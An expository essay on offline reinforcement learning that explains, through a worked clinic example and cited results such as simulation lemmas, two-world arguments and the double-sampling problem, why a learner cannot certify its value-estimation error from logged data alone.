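# Why a learner from logged data cannot certify its own estimation error without knowing the true environment

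## Logged data, learned models and the errors a learner would want to know

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the learner, searches for a rule that earns as much reward as possible over many steps, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot run trials. It has only a fixed record of decisions that other people or programs made and what followed each one. Medicine is an obvious application. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a partly trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, whereas the treatment histories of real patients already exist.

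From such a record, a learner can build a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to predict the results of a new way of treating them. Anyone acting on the prediction would want to know how far off it might be. This is hard to determine because the error is the difference between the model and the world, and the learner has only the model and the record. The learner can still bound some errors but not others, so it helps to distinguish the two kinds from the start.

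### A clinic and its log

Suppose a clinic treats one kind of infection with two drugs, A and B. At each weekly visit, a doctor records whether the case is mild or severe and prescribes one of the drugs. A week later, the doctor records whether the patient has recovered and, if not, prescribes again. After some years the clinic has records of 20,000 patients. At the first visit, 70% of the cases were mild and 30% were severe. Doctors prescribed the two drugs about equally often for mild cases, but only ten of the 6,000 severe patients received drug B.

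The condition the doctor notes is the *state*, s, and the drug is the *action*, a. The *reward*, r, is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Each row of the *log* holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, s′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and π(a|s) is the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s. The policy the doctors followed is the *logging policy*, π_D, often called the "behaviour policy". A *target policy*, π, is one whose results somebody wants to predict. Suppose the clinic's director wants to know what would happen if every patient got drug B.

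The *true environment*, P, consists of the actual probabilities of each reward and next state after each action in each state. Nobody at the clinic knows P. The learner's estimate of it is the *learned model*, P̂. In an example this small, the learner can fit the model by counting, for instance, what share of mild patients on drug A recovered. With thousands of possible states, a neural network might estimate these probabilities instead.

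The *value* of a policy, J(π), is the total reward to expect when π makes the decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, follow the usual convention of shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E_π means the average over everything that could happen under π in the true environment. With γ close to 1, the value of a policy at the clinic is roughly the proportion of patients who eventually recover. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a target policy from a log that a different policy produced.

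One more quantity comes up constantly. The *occupancy* of a policy, d^π(s,a), is how often the policy visits each state-action pair in the true environment, with later visits discounted like the rewards. Write d^D(s,a) for the frequency of the same pair in the process that generated the log. *Coverage* is a matter of comparing the two, and Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the common measure, the largest ratio of one to the other:

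C_π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

If the target policy would visit a pair that the logging policy never visits, the ratio is infinite. The learner also does not know the occupancy. The clinic can read the share of severe cases at the first visit from its log, but the share at the second visit depends on how well the first prescription worked, so under a new policy it depends on P.

Hospital logs have the same form but are larger. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They divided each stay into four-hour intervals. Each of the 25 possible actions paired one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward came at the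 end and was positive for survival and negative for death.

Target policies can differ greatly from what doctors do. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, fitted a rule for when to start vasopressin, a second blood-pressure drug. In records from 227 hospitals not used in the fitting, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%.

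### Prediction error, model error, value error

In the clinic example, suppose for now that γ is 0, so that only recovery after the first prescription counts. The learner fits its model on 10,000 patients and holds out the other 10,000. The patients used for fitting include five severe cases on drug B, four of whom recovered, so the model estimates the chance of recovery at 0.8. Suppose the true chance is 0.5. Four or more of five patients would then recover about one time in five, so the high estimate could have arisen by chance. Suppose also that the model is exactly right everywhere else, with a recovery probability of 0.9 for a mild case on either drug and 0.6 for a severe case on drug A.

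*Prediction error* is how often the model gets the outcome wrong for patients like those in the log, treated the way doctors treated them. The model gives every patient a better than even chance of recovery, so it predicts recovery for everyone. That prediction is wrong for 10% of the mild cases and about 40% of the severe ones, or 19% overall. The model's mistake about severe cases on drug B barely affects this figure, because those patients make up 0.05% of the log.

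*Model error* is the gap between P̂ and P at a single state-action pair. It is 0.3 for severe cases on drug B and zero for every other pair.

*Value error* is the gap between the predicted and the true value of a policy. For the policy of giving drug B to everyone, the model predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. The true value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The difference of 0.09 equals the model error (0.3) times the occupancy (0.3). Since the doctors' policy has a value of about 0.81, the director would expect an improvement of six percentage points but get a loss of three.

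So a single mistake that does not show up in the prediction error determines whether the new policy looks better or worse than the old one. The mistake has weight 0.0005 in the log and 0.3 under the target policy, so C_π is 600.

Gottesman and colleagues found both problems in real data. Their learner tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, though there was hardly any record of it. Their fitted model also predicted values that were far too high. On their scale, the physicians' policy scores about 30 and a score of 50 corresponds to no deaths. The model's estimate for the new policy was as high as 70, which would require both no deaths and much shorter stays.

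When treatment runs over several visits, model errors accumulate. Two results in Jiang and Xie's survey combine into a general bound, for the case where the learner knows the rewards and has only the next-state probabilities to estimate:

|J_P̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ (γ V_max / (1 − γ)) × the average of ‖P̂(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a)‖₁ over d^π

J_P̂(π) is the value that the learned model predicts, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all next states. The bound is correct and has the same form as the clinic's 0.3 × 0.3, but the learner cannot compute its right-hand side because it depends on the unknown P, both directly and through d^π.

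### Bounds with and without unknown terms

This difference has a standard name in statistical learning theory. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, separates empirical bounds, which contain only quantities computable from the data, from oracle bounds, which contain unknown ones. An empirical bound gives a numerical guarantee, for instance that the error rate is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99, and Alquier calls this a numerical certificate. An oracle bound might state that a method's error exceeds the smallest achievable error by no more than some small amount. Researchers can learn a good deal from this about the method and whether more data would help, but they cannot compute a number from it because they don't know the smallest achievable error.

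A *certificate* is a bound on an error that the learner can compute from the log and some stated assumptions, and that holds with a stated probability. Jiang and Xie derive a bound on value error that grows with the square root of C_π, but they note that C_π is "generally inaccessible", because it depends on the true environment. A learner could assume that C_π is at most 600 and, given their other assumptions, compute a numerical bound, but that bound would be only as trustworthy as the assumption about C_π.

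### Certifying the prediction error

For prediction error there is a certificate that needs very little. Fix a classifier, say the clinic's model with its guess of recovery for everyone, and try it on n held-out patients. Let q̂ be the share it gets wrong and q its true error rate on patients of this kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives for any positive t:

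E[ exp(tn(q − q̂)) ] ≤ exp(nt²/8)

A non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Applied to the exponential above, this makes the probability that q − q̂ exceeds some margin x at most exp(nt²/8 − ntx). The choice t = 4x makes that expression as small as possible, namely exp(−2nx²). The same argument covers an error in the other direction, which doubles the probability. Setting 2·exp(−2nx²) equal to δ and solving for x gives the result: with probability at least 1 − δ,

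|q̂ − q| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. If the clinic's model errs on 19% of the held-out patients, the director can state with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is between 17.6% and 20.4%. The formula includes neither P nor the number of parameters in the model.

The classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves the bound for one particular classifier and a data set that played no part in training it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that somebody who tries many models on the same test set and keeps the best will underestimate its error, sometimes substantially. If the list of M candidates is fixed in advance, an argument that Alquier sets out extends the bound to all of them by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2M/δ).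 A thousand candidates would widen the clinic's margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

Held-out testing works so well here because the held-out patients come from the same population that the error rate is about, and every row contains the outcome that the model tried to predict. The error rate is therefore an average of things the clinic has observed. The value of the doctors' own policy is also an average of observed outcomes over the right population, so the clinic can certify it to within the same 1.4 points. Gottesman and colleagues could likewise estimate the value of their physicians' policy with high confidence.

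A new policy changes the population. Levine and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of answering "what if" questions, because machine learning tools mostly assume that future cases resemble the training cases, while a new policy is meant to act differently from the one that produced the log. At the clinic, the held-out half contains about five severe patients on drug B. Hoeffding's inequality applied to those five gives a margin of 61 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. If the log had contained no such patients, it would have been compatible with any recovery rate for them.

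The problem is worse when the learner must act over several steps. Levine and colleagues recount a result about imitation in which an expert labels every logged state with the best action, which is more help than a learner usually gets. Suppose a policy trained on these labels errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes still grows as H²ε. At each step the policy may slip into a state unlike any in the log, where ε no longer applies, and it may then keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. If the expert instead labels the states that the new policy itself reaches, the guarantee grows only as Hε. For ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the two guarantees are roughly one mistake per patient and one mistake per ten patients.

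Some measures of value are also not averages of observed quantities, even on the logged population. The main example is the squared Bellman error. It compares a value estimate at one step with the expected reward plus the estimate at the next step, but each row of the log shows only one of the possible next states.

Certifying a new policy's value therefore requires information that a list of states, actions and outcomes does not contain. This might be the probabilities with which the doctors chose each drug, a restricted family of environments that is sure to include the true one, or results from a few new patients given the new treatment. Researchers disagree about which of these a learner can reasonably assume it has, and some impossibility results suggest that in the worst case there is no good substitute for knowing the environment itself.

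## The case that a log alone certifies nothing about untried actions

Value error has an exact formula, and a learner that could evaluate it could certify how wrong its prediction was. Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the original to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on how a learner should explore. The derivation is short and shows where the true environment enters the formula.

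### An exact formula for value error

Write V(s) for the total reward to expect when a patient starts in state s and policy π makes the decisions in the true environment. Write V̂(s) for the learned model's prediction of the same quantity, and r(s,a) and r̂(s,a) for the true and the estimated average reward. Each value equals the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

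V(s) = E_a[ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

V̂(s) = E_a[ r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) ]

Here E_a averages over the actions that π might choose, and Σ adds up over the next states s′. Now subtract the first line from the second. The two sums differ both in their probabilities and in their values. To separate these differences, add and subtract γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′), which combines the true probabilities with the model's values. This gives

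V̂(s) − V(s) = E_a[ g(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) (V̂(s′) − V(s′)) ]

where

g(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γ Σ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V̂(s′)

The quantity g(s,a) is the model error at one state-action pair, converted into units of reward. The remaining term is the original gap, V̂ − V, one step later and at a state drawn from the true environment. Substitute the formula into itself and another g appears, discounted once, at the state the policy would really reach. Repeating this forever gives

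J_P̂(π) − J(π) = E_π[ g(s₀,a₀) + γ g(s₁,a₁) + γ² g(s₂,a₂) + … ] = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d^π(s,a) g(s,a)

The last sum runs over all state-action pairs, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the occupancies add up to 1. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, write out these steps for known rewards. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) contains a different proof, which uses a run that follows one environment for j steps and the other from then on, and adds up the changes in value as j grows.

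For example, suppose a severe patient gets drug B at up to two weekly visits, with no discounting. A patient who does not recover stays severe. The true chance of recovery at each visit is 0.5, but the model's estimate is 0.8. The true value is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the model's estimated value is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the value error is 0.21.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the version of the formula for a fixed number of steps. At the first visit, the model overstates recovery by 0.3. It also underestimates the share of patients who go on to a second visit by 0.3. Because it values that visit at 0.8, this subtracts 0.24 and leaves 0.06. At the second visit the model again overstates recovery by 0.3, but only half the patients actually reach it, so this adds 0.15. The total is 0.21, which matches the model's actual error. The model predicts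 that only a fifth of patients reach the second visit. A learner that used this fifth as the weight would calculate 0.12 and understate its own error by almost half.

### Which terms need the true environment

The learner has π, r̂, P̂ and V̂. It does not have r, P or d^π.

The learner can remove one of these unknowns if the derivation adds and subtracts γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) instead. The errors are then weighted by how often π visits each pair inside the learned model, which the learner can compute by simulation. However, the true value function V, which the learner doesn't know, takes the place of V̂. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), on taking patients off machines that support the heart, quotes this version from Yu and colleagues (2020). In the two-visit case, this version gives 0.15 for the first visit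 and 0.06 for the second, which again add up to 0.21.

| Term | Weighted by true occupancy | Weighted by the model's occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| How often π visits each pair | needs P | computable |
| Value of the next states | V̂, computable | V, needs P |
| Error in the transition probabilities | needs P | needs P |
| Error in the rewards | needs r | needs r |

A bound can remove the true value function as well. The total variation distance, TV, between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Both P̂ and P add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value leaves Σ (P̂ − P) V̂ unchanged, and only the spread of the values matters. That spread is at most V_max. Therefore

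|J_P̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × the average over d^π of [ |r̂ − r| + γ V_max TV(P̂, P) ]

When the rewards are known, this is half the general bound that follows from Jiang and Xie's results. The same reasoning works with the model's occupancy, and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a bound of that form. Its weights are computable and it contains no value function, but it still contains the distance between P̂ and P at every pair the policy visits in the model. No rearrangement removes that term, and the log has no data for estimating it for a drug that nobody has received.

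Tighter error bounds do not help much either. Suppose the model is guaranteed never to misplace more than 5% of the probability at any step. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ be 0.99, so that no policy can be worth more than 100. The original simulation lemma then bounds the value error by 495, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 100 anyway. Lobel and Parr's improved bound is 83, and they construct a case that attains it. In their case, the true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model has a 5% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. A small model error can therefore produce a large value error. The 5% guarantee is also itself a claim about P that somebody had to supply.

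Researchers can fill in all the unknowns when they build the environment themselves. *Depth or Description?* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which every error bound held in every recorded case. When the true error terms were used, the median ratio of one bound to the oracle's figure was 1.002. The paper states that these results describe a known generator and provide no confidence bound for an unknown environment.

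### Two worlds with the same log

A different argument shows that no formula can certify the error from the log alone. A bound with unknown terms does not establish this, because a formula without them might exist that nobody has found yet.

Suppose the clinic's log covered only 1,000 patients, all of whom had received drug A. The director wants to know what share of patients would recover on drug B. Drug B cures 90% of patients in one possible world and 10% in another, while drug A works equally well in both worlds. Because every row of the log concerns drug A, any particular log is equally probable in both worlds.

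Suppose a method turns a log into an interval for drug B's cure rate, and the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time in both worlds. Then it excludes 0.9 at most 5% of the time in the first world, and 0.1 at most 5% of the time in the second. Since logs have the same distribution in both worlds, the intervals do too, so both limits hold in either world. The interval must therefore contain both 0.1 and 0.9 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, its width is at least 0.8.

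The same problem applies to single estimates. For any estimate x, the distances from x to 0.9 and to 0.1 add up to at least 0.8. Averaged over all possible logs, the mean errors in the two worlds also add up to at least 0.8, so one of them must be at least 0.4. Always answering 0.5 without reading the log gives a mean error of exactly 0.4 in each world, and no method has a smaller worst-case mean error.

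The result is starker with more than two possible worlds. If the interval must be valid for every cure rate from 0 to 1, its average width is at least 0.95, because each rate must fall inside it at least 95% of the time. A statistician could match that width without using the log, by reporting "between 0 and 1" 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise.

The argument applies to any method, even a large neural network with unlimited computing time, and to any amount of data on drug A, even a million patients. It assumes only that a certificate must hold in every environment that has not been ruled out. *Relatively Smart* (2026), a paper in learning theory, formalizes this requirement by defining a certifier as sound if it never underestimates the learner's error for any distribution in the assumed class.

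Zhu and colleagues construct a case where the learned model fits all the observed data but is wrong about an untried action. An agent chooses among three actions, each leading to a good state worth c or a bad state worth nothing. Its model predicts that all three lead to the bad state. Its planner considers only the first two and breaks ties in favour of the first, so the agent always takes the first action, which does lead to the bad state. The model is therefore right about every observed step, however long the agent runs, even though the third action would have led to the good state.

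Whether the model or the planner's narrow search caused the loss depends on how often the second action would have succeeded, and the agent never took that action. Any estimate of the planner's share of the loss has a worst-case mean error of at least c/2, by the same reasoning that gave 0.4 in the clinic example.

### An action that is merely rare

A real clinic might well have given drug B to somebody. But if the doctors choose it for each patient with probability 0.001, the probability that none of 1,000 patients receives it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

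*Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) uses a standard formula from the statistician Lucien Le Cam for such cases. If two candidate environments are equally likely beforehand, the best test for telling them apart errs with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is now the total variation distance between the distributions of their records. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the test is no better than a coin toss. For the clinic with the rare drug, TV is about 0.52, so the best test still picks the wrong environment about 24% of the time, even though the cure rate is nine times higher in one than in the other.

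Confidence intervals are limited in the same way. Logs without drug B make up 37% of all logs and are equally probable in both worlds. A 95% interval can miss 0.9 on at most 5% of logs and 0.1 on at most another 5%, so it must contain both values on at least 27% of logs.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliably improving a policy is impossible without further assumptions when the coverage ratio C_π is infinite, as it is if the doctors never use drug B. With the rare drug, the ratio is finite but still 1,000, so among 1,000 patients the clinic should expect only one on drug B.

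### The trilemma for robot plans

A clinic with two drugs and two kinds of patient could eventually try both drugs on both kinds, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so any log contains only finitely many of their possible combinations. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-world argument to this setting.

A robot has a roughly accurate simulator and a few recorded one-step movements of the real machine. Before it runs a proposed fixed sequence of control inputs, a certifier must either decline or return a tube, a set of possible states for each moment of the plan. If the robot is guaranteed to stay inside the tube and the tube stays clear of every obstacle, the plan is safe.

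An engineer would want such a certifier to meet three requirements. The tube should be sound, meaning that it contains the robot's path for every machine consistent with the recorded movements. It should have finite width, since an infinitely wide tube can't help the robot avoid a wall. And the certifier should require no assumptions about the simulator's error away from the recorded points. Huang and colleagues prove that no deterministic certifier can meet all three requirements once a plan passes through a region without data.

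The proof perturbs the machine only near a single point. It starts with a smooth simulator error that fits the data and follows the plan under that error. At some moment the plan reaches a combination of state and input surrounded by a small ball that contains no recorded movement and no other point of the plan. The proof uses a smooth "bump" function that equals 1 at the centre of this ball and 0 everywhere outside it. It then defines two machines, one that adds the bump, scaled by a number *a*, to one coordinate of the next state, and one that subtracts it.

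Both machines fit the data equally well, because the bump is zero at every recorded point. They also follow the same path until the plan reaches the centre of the ball, and one step later they are 2a apart. The certifier receives the same inputs for both machines, so it returns the same tube for both, and a tube that contains both paths has a half-width of at least a. The data place no limit on a, so no finite width is enough.

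If the engineer assumes bounds on the slope and curvature of the simulator's error, a is limited, because a tall bump in a small ball must have steep sides. When the gap in the data is small, the curvature bound determines the limit, and halving the gap's radius cuts the largest permitted a to a quarter. Data near the plan therefore become useful under these smoothness assumptions. The minimum width stays above zero, and later steps can magnify it, but it need not be large. In a simulated vehicle with six state variables, the guaranteed minimum half-width was positive for all 64 perturbations that Huang and colleagues examined, and never more than 0.04.

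Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, showed that a confidence interval for a probability density cannot shrink at a faster rate for smoother densities if it must remain valid across a whole class defined by smoothness. A learner therefore cannot keep that guarantee and also claim an interval that shrinks faster when the data suggest that the density is very smooth. Low found exceptions, such as some classes defined by the shape of the density.

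Huang and colleagues also tested methods that extend error estimates from the data to regions without data. One of these measures the simulator's error on the recorded movements and applies the same margin everywhere. On vehicle plans far from the data, its tubes contained the true path 42% of the time with 25 recorded movements, but only 4.5% of the time with 400. All the extra data came from a corridor that these plans did not use, so it narrowed the margin without testing the plans. Huang and colleagues' own certifier did not certify these plans, but it depends on a smoothness bound that somebody has to supply from outside the data.

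### Outcomes without a limit

In the clinic example, an estimate of drug B's cure rate can be off by at most 1, because cure rates lie between 0 and 1. If outcomes have no known limit, the learner cannot certify its error even for actions that appear many times in the log. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) established this result for estimating a mean.

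Suppose a company has made the same kind of investment 1,000 times and recorded each payoff, and each investment had a 0.00001 chance of an extra payoff of 1,000,000. That chance adds 10 to the expected payoff. But there is a 99% probability that the extra payoff never occurs in the 1,000 investments, in which case the log looks the same as it would if the chance did not exist. A larger, rarer payoff can raise the expected payoff by any amount and be even less likely to appear in the log. A rare loss can lower the expected payoff in the same way.

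The theorem covers any family of distributions that meets three conditions. Every member has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some member, and a mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a test of the hypothesis that the mean is zero rejects at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true. Then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

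The proof, which *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* gives in full, uses a mixture with mean zero whose samples usually look like samples from a distribution with a different mean. Let Q be a distribution with mean 10, and suppose the test rejects with probability β when the data come from Q. Now consider a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/j, and otherwise draws from a distribution with mean −10(j − 1). The two parts' contributions to the mean cancel, so the mixture has mean zero. But n draws from the mixture all come from Q with probability (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as j grows. The test therefore rejects a distribution with mean zero with probability arbitrarily close to β. That probability may not exceed 5%, so β may not exceed 5% either.

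It follows that no method can guarantee a bounded confidence interval for the mean without some restriction on the distribution. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, start from this result and show that knowing the range of outcomes, such as 0 to 1, is enough to construct intervals that are valid at every sample size and close to the best possible length in large samples. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the clinic a certificate for its doctors' own policy, also assumes a known range. The clinic meets that assumption by recording recovery as 0 or 1.

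### Why convergence is not a certificate

Many estimators are proven to converge to the truth as data accumulate. Under the usual theorem, each environment has some number of records beyond which the error is small. That number depends on the environment, which the learner does not know, so the learner cannot use the theorem to tell whether its log is large enough.

In the clinic example, if the doctors give drug B with any fixed positive probability, however small, the share of recoveries among patients on drug B converges to the true cure rate as the log grows. But for a log of any size n, if that probability is 0.01/n, the log contains no patient on drug B about 99% of the time. So the director cannot choose a log size that is large enough for every positive probability.

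The widely used t-test has the same weakness. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* shows how to construct a distribution that makes it fail at any given sample size. For 1,000 records, suppose each outcome is 0.00001 with probability 0.99999 and −0.99999 otherwise, so that the mean is zero. About 99% of the time, all the records are identical and slightly positive. The estimated spread is then zero, and the test puts the mean above zero at any confidence level. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% is therefore wrong at least 99% of the time. An interval based on Hoeffding's inequality would have remained valid, because the outcomes all lie between −1 and 1.

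A finite-sample bound states how many records are enough for every environment in a class, which a convergence result alone does not. Jiang and Xie stress this difference for decisions over many steps, where one standard estimator converges to the right value but can require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When the governing equations are known

Engineers certify predictions about things nobody has tried. For example, they can compute the temperatures in a building that does not exist yet and bound the error of the computation. This is not a counterexample, because the engineer has something that the clinic lacks.

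Suppose an approximate method for solving 4x = 10 returns 2.4. Since 4 × 2.4 = 9.6, the difference from 10, called the residual, is 0.4. Dividing the residual by 4 gives the error, 0.1, without requiring the exact solution. For a system of equations Ax = b, the error is at most the size of the residual times the size of the inverse of A. This bound can be computed because A and b are known.

The equation for V at the start of the derivation is a system of this kind. If a learner knew P and r, it could substitute its estimate V̂ into the equation and compute the residual in every state. The value error would be at most the largest residual divided by 1 − γ. Apart from its sign, each residual is the average of g over the policy's actions in that state. The same error formula therefore applies to an engineer and to a learner with a log, but only the engineer knows the coefficients.

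*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a compressed model of the air temperatures in a data centre, which engineers built in the early 2010s from roughly a hundred measurement points and used to control the cooling. An analytical error bound determined when the controller could rely on a prediction. Ghosh argues that learned world models, which play the same role in AI systems, have no comparable bound.

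Some constants in the older methods' bounds were measured at one installation and did not carry over to another, and the methods' certified predictions reached only seconds ahead. A more basic limit is that a residual bounds the distance between a computed answer and the exact solution of the equations, but does not show whether the equations describe the building correctly. People trust the equations because of a long history of experiments elsewhere, but the clinic has no such equations for how patients respond to drug B.

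### How far the impossibility reaches

The two-world argument rules out only certificates that assume nothing about untried actions. A log can still support a bound on a policy that sometimes takes an untried action.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients on drug A recovered, and the director is considering giving the untried drug B to a random tenth of future patients and drug A to the rest. Hoeffding's inequality puts drug A's cure rate between 55.7% and 64.3% with 95% confidence. Drug B's could be anything from 0 to 100%, but it affects only a tenth of the patients. The new policy's cure rate therefore lies between about 50% and 68%. With decisions over several steps, the uncertainty from untried actions depends on the chance that the policy ever reaches one. That chance depends only on the steps before the untried action, so a learner with plenty of data about those steps can estimate it.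 The argument is most damaging for policies that are likely to take untried actions early and repeatedly.

Narrowing down drug B's own cure rate requires an assumption from outside the log. If a pharmacologist is sure that the two drugs are similar enough for their cure rates to differ by at most five percentage points, drug B's rate lies between about 51% and 69%. This interval is valid if the pharmacologist is right, but a log with no patients on drug B could never show that the pharmacologist was wrong.

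A few new patients on drug B would also distinguish the two worlds. So would a log in which the doctors had sometimes prescribed drug B with known probabilities.

Ruling out one of the two worlds takes evidence about drug B that the clinic's log does not contain. A doctor would probably have some from chemistry, animal studies or trials in other hospitals, and so have some idea whether the drug cures 90% of patients or 10%. Such evidence is a good reason to trust some predictions about untried drugs, and a learned model that draws on it may predict drug B's cure rate very well.

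## Errors that cannot be measured even where data are plentiful

Suppose the clinic's log has plenty of records of every drug in every kind of patient. Every action has then been tried, so the two-world argument no longer applies. In large problems, however, the learner still cannot measure the error in its value estimates by comparing its prediction at each visit with what happened next. This comparison measures a different quantity, and the log may not contain the information needed to correct it.

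### From Bellman error to value error

Let f(s,a) be an estimate of the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the target policy π afterwards. Write f(s′,π) for the average of f over the actions π might choose in the next state. The *Bellman error* of f at a state-action pair is

b(s,a) = f(s,a) − E[ r + γ f(s′,π) | s,a ]

where E averages over the rewards and next states that the true environment might produce. The true values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere. If f comes from a learned model, b is the same quantity as g in the exact formula for value error, but the definition also covers estimates made without any model. Jiang and Xie prove that the formula holds for these estimates too: the value J_f(π) that f predicts for the policy differs from J(π) by the average of b over d^π, divided by 1 − γ.

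Positive and negative Bellman errors can cancel in this average. A learner that does not know d^π cannot tell whether errors that cancel in the log would also cancel under the target policy, so researchers usually square them first. Let ℰ(f) be the average of b² over the population that the log came from. Jiang and Xie's argument then gives

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ (√C_π / (1 − γ)) × √ℰ(f)

If γ is 0.9, the coverage ratio C_π is 4 and ℰ(f) is 0.0001, the value error is at most 0.2. Suppose someone can guarantee the value of C_π. Then the only unknown left is ℰ(f), which is an average over the logged population, like the prediction error that held-out testing could certify.

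### One next state per row

Measuring b is difficult because it contains an average over next states, while each row of the log records only one. The obvious substitute is the reward r and next state s′ recorded in that row. Using them gives an *observed score*, the average of (f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π))² over the log.

For any number c and any random quantity X with mean m, the average of (c − X)² is (c − m)² plus the variance of X. Taking X to be r + γf(s′,π) gives, on average,

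observed score = ℰ(f) + the average of Var( r + γ f(s′,π) | s,a )

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that minimizing the observed score does not generally minimize the squared Bellman error. This is because the noise term in the score depends on f. Ordinary prediction also has a noise term, since nobody can predict a fair coin flip, but that noise is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the lowest score also has the lowest error.

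For example, suppose a treatment takes two weeks. After one week, half the patients have improved. Everyone who improved recovers a week later, and nobody else does. The correct values are 0.5 at the start, 1 for improved patients and 0 for the others. Compare them with an estimate that moves the last two values halfway towards 0.5, using a log with equally many rows from each week and no discounting:

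| Estimate (start, improved, not improved) | Squared Bellman error | Noise | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |

The wrong estimate gets half the score of the correct one. More patients would not help, because these scores are already averages for an unlimited log.

With only three states, the learner can avoid the problem by averaging over all patients in the same state before squaring, but it cannot do this if each state is a long list of test results and no two patients have the same list.

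Two independent next states for the same state and action would also be enough. If X₁ and X₂ are independent, the average of (c − X₁)(c − X₂) is (c − m)², with no noise term. Leemon Baird proposed this in 1995, and researchers call the lack of a second sample the *double-sampling problem*. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that with such pairs a learner can find a candidate with nearly the lowest Bellman error under almost no assumptions about the candidates. But the pairs have to come from a simulator or a system that someone can return to an earlier state, which is impossible with a patient. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) notes that logged data cannot supply them.

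If a learner knew the ratio of d^π to d^D at every state-action pair, it could avoid squaring by weighting each logged row by that ratio and averaging the unsquared errors. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) analyses a method of this kind. The method's guarantee requires a class of candidate weights that can represent the true ratios, which depend on the true environment.

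### The same log with two different errors

Suppose the clinic describes every patient in such detail that each state appears in the log only once. Each patient gets one treatment, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The learner's estimate is 0.5 for everyone.

In one possible world, a separate coin toss decides whether each patient recovers, so two patients in exactly the same state can have different outcomes. The expected payoff is 0.5 in every state, so an estimate of 0.5 has a squared Bellman error of 0. In another possible world, one coin toss per state fixed the outcome for all patients in that state before the clinic opened. The expected payoff in each state is either 0 or 1, so the same estimate is off by 0.5 in every state and its squared Bellman error is 0.25.

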